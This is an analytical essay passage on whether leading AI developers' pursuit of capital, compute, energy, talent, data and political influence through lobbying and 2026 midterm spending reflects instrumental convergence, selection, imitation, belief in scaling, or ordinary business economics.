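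Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their lobbying spending fastest, from almost nothing. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta still spends far more than either, with $7.1 million in the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). However, Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, children's online safety and many other issues, so their totals overstate what they spend lobbying on AI.

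Part of Google's jump in lobbying spending in 2025 comes from a difference in counting. Issue One counts all of Alphabet and reports an increase of nearly 12 percent over 2024, which implies a 2024 total of just under $15 million instead of $12.1 million. The 2026 figure also covers Alphabet. It adds $4.13 million for the first quarter, from Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), to $5.3 million for the second, from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

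Published totals for the other companies disagree too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter, but the amounts in their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Adding outside lobbying firms' reports to a company's own also inflates the total, because the company's reports are supposed to include those firms' fees already. For OpenAI from late 2023 to 2025, Ithildin gets $6.95 million this way, compared with $5.01 million from OpenAI's own reports.

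Some of the growth in AI lobbying reflects how many industries the technology affects, rather than anything particular to AI companies. The share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI at some point in the year rose from 11 percent in 2022 to 26 percent, or 3,570 people, in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. In 2023, the groups that mentioned AI in their lobbying reports already included Coca-Cola, Nike and the main American sports leagues.

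### Power and permits, or safety rules?

Lobbying reports list subjects but give only one spending total for all of them, so they don't show how much a company spent on each. They also list bills without giving the company's position on them.

Several developers have lobbied for help with building infrastructure. In early 2026, Anthropic reported lobbying on energy infrastructure and permits, and OpenAI on cloud computing and infrastructure. Meta listed energy infrastructure in the second quarter. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $420,000 a year later, according to Axios. Anthropic also lobbied on funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme. In the third quarter it lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI,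 Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic had already promised to pay for grid upgrades, so it may have supported the bill, but its lobbying report doesn't show whether it did.

In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on testing frontier models for cybersecurity risks, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for developers that share information. Anthropic lobbied on issues including AI oversight and chip export controls. It also lobbied on military procurement and acceptable use, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon.

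Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter gives a rough idea of its priorities. Three of its seven lobbyists worked under the energy heading, where they contacted only Congress. All seven worked under the computer industry heading, where they also contacted the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. That heading covers energy infrastructure as well as model rules and export controls, so energy lobbying can't be completely separated from the rest.

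A company can benefit from both kinds of lobbying at once. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that the campaign was as much about winning government support for the industry as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Nearly every developer would gain from faster permits and cheaper power, but their interests differ on safety rules, and in 2026 they took that disagreement into the elections.

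### Opposite sides in the midterms

Leading the Future began in August 2025. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It wants a single national approach to AI regulation to replace the states' separate rules. Its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt a White House plan for overriding state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026).

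The network says it raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Brockman's money was his own and not OpenAI's, so whether it counts as OpenAI seeking influence depends on whether one treats its president's personal donations as part of the company's activity. In September 2026 he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

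In February 2026 Anthropic backed the other side by promising $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Public First Action later reported raising $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). Anthropic's share, about $40 million, was seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

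Anthropic also set up a conventional corporate political action committee called AnthroPAC. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, and it gives to candidates in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Google and Microsoft have similar committees.

Meta concentrated on state politics. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), though it may have spent less. In a California state filing, OpenAI (2026) named the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition as a committee it sponsors.

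Most of the federal spending came in the primaries. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on them and then largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarised a few days before the election. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, including $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation. The other network was probably Public First's, which would have spent about $23 million. These figures understate the total effort because they leave out lobbying, spending in the states and advertisements by non-profit groups.

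Bores lost in June, and Leading the Future backed dozens of candidates who won. But it spent mostly on candidates who would probably have won anyway, and most of its riskier choices lost in November. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats took both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Leading the Future had spent tens of millions of dollars to make lawmakers friendlier to the industry, but many of the lawmakers it now faces promised to investigate the industry.

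These contests fit the convergence reading in one way, because people who wanted opposite laws both sought influence over who would write them. Influence differs from compute, though, because one side's gain is often the other's loss. Two developers who each buy a data centre both gain compute, but if they each spend $20 million on opposite sides of a vote, the law may be the same as if neither had spent anything.

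Political spending reveals more about a developer's goals than buying chips does, because the developer has to choose which policies to support. Anthropic's donations are some evidence that it wants safety rules, although a rule can also help the company that supports it by burdening its rivals.

### What each resource can turn into

One test of a resource's generality is what a company could do with it after giving up frontier AI. The table applies this test to all six resources.

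| Resource | Can the company sell it? | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | It is already money | Almost anything |
| Compute | Yes, by renting it out or reselling the hardware, though chips age quickly | Scientific computing, cloud services, running other firms' models |
| Energy | Often, if the contract and the grid connection allow it | Any business that can use power in the same place |
| Researchers | No, though another company may pay a licence fee in a deal that lets it hire them | Other technical work, if they agree to stay |
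| Data | Rarely, because licences and privacy promises usually restrict resale | Search, market research and a few other products |
| Political influence | No, though a permit may pass to whoever buys the site | Other regulated businesses, while the company's allies hold office |

Capital is by far the most general resource. Compute comes next, and it changes hands easily, as SpaceX has shown by renting computers to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Energy is nearly as useful in principle, but it is tied to a place, so a gigawatt in Ohio is of little help to a factory in Texas.

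Researchers have broad skills, but a company benefits from them only if the researchers are willing to do the work it wants. A team that joined to build the most capable AI might not stay to improve a shopping app.

Data and permits have much narrower uses. Permission to build a gas-fired power station in one county has no use in the next, and a licence to train on Reddit posts is worth very little to a company that doesn't train models. Such a company could still gain from allies in Congress, so political influence is more flexible than the permits and laws it produces. But a company can't store influence, which fades when those allies lose their seats.

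Money also converts into data more easily than data converts into money. Meta bought a stake in Scale AI within weeks, and a developer could license a newspaper archive almost as quickly. To make money from the archive, the developer would usually have to train a model on it and find customers for the model. Unlike holding cash, buying data is therefore a bet on the developer's product, and it is better evidence that the developer plans to build AI than that it wants resources useful for any goal.

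## Do developers with different missions behave alike, and is that convergence or selection?

The leading developers all want to build very capable AI, but they give different reasons. If those reasons really differ and the companies still pursue the same resources, their behaviour fits the convergence reading. It would also fit several other explanations, some of which don't require any company to have worked out what it needed to achieve its goal.

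### What the developers say they are for

OpenAI (2019) described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". These statements are so similar that any of the three companies could adopt another's without changing its plans.

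The others differ more. In a July 2025 letter quoted by PPC Land, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wants "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", so that people can direct it towards whatever they value. xAI, now a SpaceX division called SpaceXAI, has the slogan "Understand the Universe", and SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the company as dedicated to "accelerating human scientific discovery". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, says it wants to unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity, which sounds more like a research interest than a plan to benefit anyone.

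| Developer | Resources it has pursued | What it has gone without |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All six | Products until 2020; a public share offering so far |
| Anthropic | All six | Its own data centres until 2026; matching Meta's pay offers |
| Google DeepMind | Compute, researchers and data, with Alphabet handling capital, energy and lobbying | Outside investors of its own |
| Meta | All six, with capital coming mostly from advertising | A new share offering |
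| SpaceXAI | Compute, energy, capital, researchers, and data from the social network X | Sole use of its computers, some of which it rents to Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | Chips, data and researchers, many of them recent graduates of Chinese universities | Outside investors in its first years |

Most gaps in the last column concern how a company gets a resource, not whether it wants it. Google DeepMind doesn't need to court investors because Alphabet funds it, but it does advertise its "unparalleled computing infrastructure". DeepSeek didn't need investors either, because Liang's hedge fund paid for it. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the American embargo on advanced chips was.

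Some of the gaps between developers have also closed. In June 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was still explaining why the company, unlike OpenAI and xAI, didn't build its own data centres, according to *Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts* (2026). By the autumn Anthropic was arranging its own sites and buying chips for them.

So the developers do behave alike, with some variation in method, but their goals are also fairly similar. All six missions involve building advanced AI, whereas Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip maker have completely different goals. The developers' similar purchases are therefore much weaker evidence of convergence than the same purchases by a museum and a shipping line would be.

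### From the mission to the money

Several developers have argued publicly that their missions require resources on this scale. OpenAI has made the most detailed argument, but it did not always hold this view. When it started as a non-profit in 2015, its founders thought progress would depend more on top researchers' ideas than on big computing clusters, according to OpenAI (2024). They had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk, a co-founder, told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", a reason based on appearances rather than research costs. Donors eventually gave about $137 million in cash.

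In early 2017 OpenAI's founders tried to work out how much compute AGI might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. (OpenAI published this account during a dispute with Musk, so it had an interest in showing that everyone involved had seen the need for money.) In 2019 OpenAI gave the public the same reasoning, saying that the most impressive AI systems used the most compute, so it would have to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Donations wouldn't cover that, so it set up an arm in which investors could earn a limited return. In October 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. For comparison, Fortune (2019) noted that the charity United Way raises $4.6 billion a year. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 raised more than 26 times that amount.

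By 2020 OpenAI had to show investors that its technology could earn money before AGI arrived, so it built its first product. OpenAI had set out to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but it now needed revenue to get capital, capital to get compute, and compute to build the AGI that was supposed to benefit everyone.

Each of those steps is reasonable enough, but the weakest part of the argument is the assumption behind them, that OpenAI had to build AGI itself. One could also try to make AGI go well by campaigning for good laws, doing safety research, or helping a more careful laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

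Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, safety researchers without a frontier model could not study those dangers or test those methods. Anthropic conceded that building such models might speed up the development of the technology it was worried about, and called the choice a difficult trade-off.

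The argument justifies having a frontier model, but it doesn't establish how much compute should go to safety once the company has one. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic allotted 6 percent of its AI research and development compute to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A defender could fairly answer that the other 94 percent produces the models that the safety researchers study, but that answer would hold equally if safety received only 1 percent.

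Dario Amodei made a different case on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised to take as long as necessary to make each system safe and not to bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times reported him as saying that the share sale had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and so "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". On this view, money buys independence as well as computers, because a company with a large reserve can delay a model or lose a customer and still pay its staff.

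Anthropic can also become answerable to more people, including shareholders and suppliers. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes pressure from shareholders to make a profit. They can't easily force the company to comply because, as thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains, the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Suppliers are harder to put off, because Anthropic owes them so much under its contracts that a long delay in releasing models could be very expensive, however loyal its shareholders are.

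Altman drew the opposite conclusion from a similar concern. In September he called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, according to The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reported that he later said he wanted to focus on the mission without the challenges of running a newly public company. But OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors that same month, so he was turning down only one source of capital.

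Anthropic president Daniela Amodei said in June 2026 that training and running models costs a lot up front, so the companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. Her explanation didn't mention a mission, and if she is right, a frontier company's mission has little effect on whether it needs investors.

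### Organisations that took another path

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it planned to sell nothing along the way. For two years it published no research and released no model, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese report. It therefore had no revenue and no user conversations to learn from.

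Safe Superintelligence (SSI) wanted capital and researchers from the beginning. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and later reached a $32 billion valuation. In July 2026 it announced an investment from Nvidia and a tenfold increase in its compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). By August it had raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

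A developer can evidently go a long time without customers. SSI also did the research first and bought most of the compute afterwards, which looks like the behavior of an agent that buys a means when it has a use for it. But Nvidia's interests could also explain the timing, because Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use and so had its own reasons to help SSI grow when it did.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took a path that OpenAI might have taken. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014 as a non-profit that would use AI to help solve major problems. It builds language models and gives them away with their training data and code, so that other scientists can study how they work. Its models are much smaller than the leading ones.

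Ai2 still acquires compute. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million in money and equipment for an Ai2 project to build open models for science. That is less than four days of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX. More compute would help Ai2, so Goal Realization holds for it as for the others. But OpenAI brought in investors when it needed more money than its donors would provide, and Ai2 remained a non-profit. One likely reason is that Ai2 can do much of what it wants with modest models, while OpenAI saw no way to build AGI with them.

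We cannot judge from two unusual organisations how common this behaviour is. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, nearly $800 million each on average, and less than 35 percent had released anything commercial. So SSI was less of an exception than it looked, and investors were willing to fund research long before there was a product. But *The Economist* would be unlikely to notice a laboratory that never raised any money, so its list may leave out many that sought few resources.

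### Who is left to compare

The resemblance among frontier developers has at least four possible explanations. Each may have reasoned from its own goal to the same means, which is the convergence reading. Developers that didn't acquire resources may have dropped out. The companies may have copied each other. Or they may all believe that progress comes from training larger models with more compute.

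The dropout explanation is a selection effect, in which the survivors share a trait because those who lacked it are gone. Suppose 100 companies set out to build frontier AI. Half are inclined to acquire a lot of resources, perhaps because their founders enjoy raising money, and half aren't. If 40 percent of the acquirers reach the frontier and only 2 percent of the others do, the frontier will have 20 acquirers and one other company. About 95 percent of frontier companies will then be acquirers, although only half of the entrants were.

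That calculation doesn't depend on the companies' goals. Suppose half of the acquirers want to get rich, half want to cure diseases, and both kinds do equally well. About ten of each will reach the frontier, and an observer will see companies with very different missions all buying computers. Instrumental convergence would produce the same pattern, but here no company's goal led it to buy anything.

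The next table keeps the same chances of success and changes only the number of acquirers among the 100 entrants. The company counts are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

| Acquirers among the entrants | Acquirers at the frontier | Others at the frontier | Acquirers' share of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 95 | 38 | 0.1 | 99.7% |

If nearly every goal leads a company to seek resources, the entrants should look like the bottom row. But someone who studies only the frontier can hardly tell that row from the one above it. Six companies picked at random from the 21 in the middle row have a 71 percent chance of all being acquirers. There are only about six real frontier developers, so the fact that all of them are acquirers is weak evidence about what the entrants were like.

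Resources still matter under selection. Acquirers do better in the example because resources help companies reach the frontier. The example therefore relies on Goal Realization. It doesn't rely on Goal Pursuit, because a company can benefit from resources it acquired for an unrelated reason, such as a founder's vanity.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. For companies that avoid compute, the true chance may be close to zero. But acquiring resources isn't enough. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft within a year.

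### Copying and common ancestry

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become so alike. They thought copying and outside pressure could cause this even when the changes made nobody more efficient. They described three ways it happens, and AI companies provide an example of each.

An organisation may have to conform to the wishes of those it depends on, which DiMaggio and Powell called coercive pressure. OpenAI said in 2024 that investors would supply the sums it now needed only in exchange for ordinary shares, so it proposed a more conventional corporate structure.

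Organisations also copy those that seem successful when they are unsure what to do. DiMaggio and Powell called this mimetic. Nobody knows how much money building AGI will take, and OpenAI treated the hundreds of billions of dollars that other companies were investing as showing "what it will really take". OpenAI may have been doing more than copying, because a company in a race has to respond to its rivals' spending whether or not it trusts their judgement. Dario Amodei hopes that a commercially successful company devoted to safety will start a "race to the top" in which other developers follow its example, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

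In the remaining route, which they called normative, people with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. So did at least the best-known founders of SSI and of Thinking Machines Lab, another new laboratory. Musk helped found OpenAI and then started xAI with 11 researchers, several of whom had worked at Google DeepMind, according to Quartz.

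The convergence reading needs independent cases. In biology, evolution is convergent when similar traits arise separately, as wings did in birds and bats. The hands of humans and chimpanzees don't qualify, because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Similarly, Anthropic's demand for compute resembles OpenAI's at least partly because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepSeek is the closest to an independent case, since its founder came from finance and it hired mostly within China, but its researchers had read the same papers as everyone else.

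### A shared belief in scale

These people brought with them the idea that models get better in a predictable way as they get bigger. Several of Anthropic's future founders helped establish this in 2019, while still at OpenAI, and then led the work on GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessors. By 2023, most people at Anthropic were increasingly convinced that rapid progress would continue.

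Shared belief and reasoning from a goal are partly compatible explanations, because a goal gives a company a reason to buy compute only if its leaders think compute will help. The two can be distinguished when a belief changes and the goal doesn't. By its own account, OpenAI wanted AI to benefit humanity before and after 2017. It didn't try to raise billions until it had decided that AGI would take a vast amount of compute, so the goal alone had not been enough to make it seek that much money.

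In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research. He thought more data and compute would still bring progress but were unlikely to repeat the great leaps of the previous decade. SSI nevertheless set out to increase its compute tenfold the following summer. Apparently a developer can seek much more compute without strong faith in scale, though Sutskever continued to think that scale helped.

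Belief in scaling can explain why developers acquire compute and the energy, capital and data that go with it. It explains little about why they seek political influence, because a developer that no longer believed in scaling would still prefer friendly regulators.

### Evidence that could separate them

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from the goal | Internal papers that work from the goal to the purchase, written before rivals bought the same thing; smaller purchases by organisations with easily satisfied goals |
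| Selection | A full list of entrants, including many that sought few resources and fell behind |
| Imitation | Purchases that follow a rival's announcement or a senior hire, including purchases that turn out to be useless |
| Belief in scale | A company that buys less compute after losing faith in scaling, although its goal stays the same |

Different explanations seem to fit different companies. OpenAI made its estimate in 2017, before most of today's frontier developers existed, so it can't have been copying them, though it did have the example of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 and supplied with money and computers. Meta's 2025 hiring spree came after Llama 4 disappointed and largely targeted rivals' staff, so it looks much more like a reaction to other companies than a deduction from the idea of personal superintelligence.

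The contrast cases slightly favour the view that developers seek resources because their goals call for them. If goals had no effect on how many resources developers sought, we would have no particular reason to expect Ai2, whose goal is easier to satisfy, to be the one that stayed small, or SSI, which wants superintelligence, to end up buying a great deal of compute. But selection also predicts that an organisation of Ai2's size won't be at the frontier. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know what many founders wanted and how much they tried to raise in their first year, before success or failure had sorted them. Investor pitches would be a good source if researchers could collect enough of them from companies that failed.

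### What if the missions aren't the real goals?

All of this assumes the missions are sincere. If every developer really wants to make money or be first, their final goals never differed and there is no convergence to explain.

There are some grounds for suspicion about Anthropic's stated mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company also warns that it may not achieve that purpose. *What could be more topical on the EAF* discusses an older complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier forward, then released models that did. The critic advises people thinking of working there to treat Anthropic like a normal frontier developer.

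Meta is open to a similar charge. In August 2026, Zuckerberg published an essay that named the concentration of power as AI's greatest risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and was paying for the compute. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had found the company's pitch, a personal AI in smart glasses, rather small for the sums involved. Either a modest goal can require enormous resources, which is the convergence reading, or Meta is pursuing something other than smart glasses.

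xAI's history is just as hard to interpret. It began as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, yet a few months later it was operating the largest AI data centre in the world. Perhaps the public benefit had never counted for much. Or perhaps it had, and a company that wants profit has as much use for a data centre as one that wants to understand the universe.

Moran notes Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in 2026 over military use of its models. This is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic put government business at risk by keeping its restrictions. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way, unless it expected to gain more customers from the dispute than it lost. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's share offering is weaker evidence, because investors were becoming harder to persuade anyway.

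A mission statement is poor evidence of a goal, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean everyone involved wants the same thing. OpenAI's researchers, investors and chief executive could disagree about what AGI is for and still all favour leasing the campus in Ohio.

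## How far does ordinary business analysis explain the same behaviour?

Economists explained large corporate purchases long before anyone wrote about instrumental convergence. A company may expect a profit, fear losing customers to a rival, or have managers who enjoy running a large company. Its suppliers may also help finance the purchase. None of these explanations requires the company to have a mission. If they account for everything the developers have bought, the convergence reading adds nothing.

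### What a gigawatt has to earn

The simplest business explanation is that developers expect compute to pay for itself. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year. Most of this is the price of the hardware, spread over the years it will last. To spread a price in this way, Epoch multiplies it by a capital recovery factor:

CRF = r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

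Here n is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the yearly return that investors and lenders require. Epoch uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings. If the required return is 10 percent, a factor of 0.24 corresponds to servers that last between five and six years.

These factors can also convert a building cost per gigawatt into a yearly cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of building a gigawatt at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The hardware then costs $7.2 billion a year and the rest $1.8 billion, for a total of $9 billion before electricity and other running costs. This is slightly more than Epoch's $8.5 billion, which uses different cost inputs. Other estimates of the building cost vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually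 cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. For Nvidia's newest chips, the manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

A developer has other costs too, such as salaries and fees to partners. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, including $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, it needs about $1.90 of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute to break even. The table applies this ratio to Epoch's yearly costs. Anthropic reportedly expected to have at least 3.5 gigawatts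 in 2026 and twice as much in 2027.

| Life of the computing hardware | Yearly cost per gigawatt | Break-even revenue per gigawatt | At 3.5 gigawatts | At 7 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | $25 billion | $86 billion | $173 billion |
| Epoch's main estimate | $8.5 billion | $16 billion | $56 billion | $113 billion |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $13 billion | $46 billion | $93 billion |

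Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. On Epoch's main estimate, that is enough to support 3.5 gigawatts. Supporting 7 gigawatts would take about two thirds more revenue, which doesn't look far-fetched for a company whose revenue had just grown 47 percent in three months. But if the chips wear out or become obsolete in three years, $68 billion isn't enough even for 3.5 gigawatts. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic rents most of its compute and so also pays for its suppliers' profits.

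OpenAI is further from breaking even. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. (The *Financial Times* reported a loss of about $13.5 billion. OpenAI's accounts are private, so outsiders can't tell which figure is right.)

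A company that cared only about money could have signed the Ohio lease. The full 8 gigawatts would cost about $68 billion a year at Epoch's rate, and OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November. But the campus won't be complete until 2032. If OpenAI's other costs were as large relative to compute as Anthropic's, it would need about $129 billion a year in revenue to support that one site. Its revenue would reach that level by 2032 if it grew 17 percent a year, and it had nearly tripled in the previous year.

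Expected profit also helps to explain why the contracts are so long. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, and it told investors that this cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. A company that expects to need the machines saves money by committing early.

This explanation is weakest on the forecast of demand. OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't rise between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Dario Amodei has said that if a developer plans for tenfold yearly growth and gets fivefold, "then you go bankrupt", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports. Business analysis takes the forecast as given, so it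 doesn't establish whether leaders believe in fast growth because of the evidence or because their plans for AGI depend on it.

### Building before a rival does

A company may also build because of what its rivals will do if it doesn't. The economist Michael Spence argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) that an established company may build more capacity than it needs in order to keep newcomers out, since they would know it could expand production as soon as they arrived. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit added that this works only if the company would want to use the capacity when newcomers arrived. Once it has paid for a factory and can't get the money back, making more goods there costs relatively little, so newcomers have reason to take the threat seriously.

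A game between two companies shows how rivalry can lead companies to build capacity even when nobody gains from it. A market is worth 10, and new capacity costs 4. If neither company builds, they share the market using their existing capacity. If only one builds, it takes the whole market. The table gives each company's profit.

| | The rival builds | The rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| **The company builds** | 1 each | Company 6, rival 0 |
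| **The company doesn't build** | Company 0, rival 6 | 5 each |

If the rival builds, the company gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the company gets 6 by building and 5 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, so both companies build and each earns 1, when each would have earned 5 if neither had built. Together they have spent 8, and each still has half the market. An observer who saw only the purchases might think both companies wanted unlimited capacity.

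The game also shows when companies should stop building. If capacity cost more than 5, neither company would want to build, whatever the other did. A third company would stay out if two had already built, because a one-third share of the market would be worth only 3.3 and capacity costs 4. Six companies would cover their costs only if the market were worth more than 24. At least six frontier developers are now building or renting capacity on a large scale, so either they expect an enormous market or some of them expect others to drop out.

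Many of the developers' contracts are hard to reverse, as Dixit's argument requires. Anthropic can't get out of most of its contracts. Its agreement with SpaceX is an exception, since Anthropic can largely cancel it with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

But SpaceX's side of that agreement doesn't fit the game well. A company that built computers to keep its rivals out of the market would be unlikely to rent them to one. SpaceX may have found that it could earn more by renting the machines to Anthropic than by using them for its own models, which is a good business reason but a different one from keeping rivals out.

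The theory also concerns capacity for serving customers, whereas Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, training and its own work. Competition can explain some of this. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes a plan to have AI improve AI, and says the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Research compute would then be another way to get ahead of them. The theory doesn't explain why the companies wanted this market. Its result would be the same if one company wanted the money for yachts and the other for cancer research.

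### Depending on suppliers that are also rivals

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation depends on another when it needs something important that few others can provide, which gives the other organisation power over it. If the dependence is mutual, the side that needs the other less has the power. Organisations try to escape this dependence by finding more suppliers, forming alliances, or buying the supplier. Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens found support for the theory in a 2013 meta-analysis. They found that organisations that depend more on others form more alliances and joint ventures, and that these arrangements increase their autonomy.

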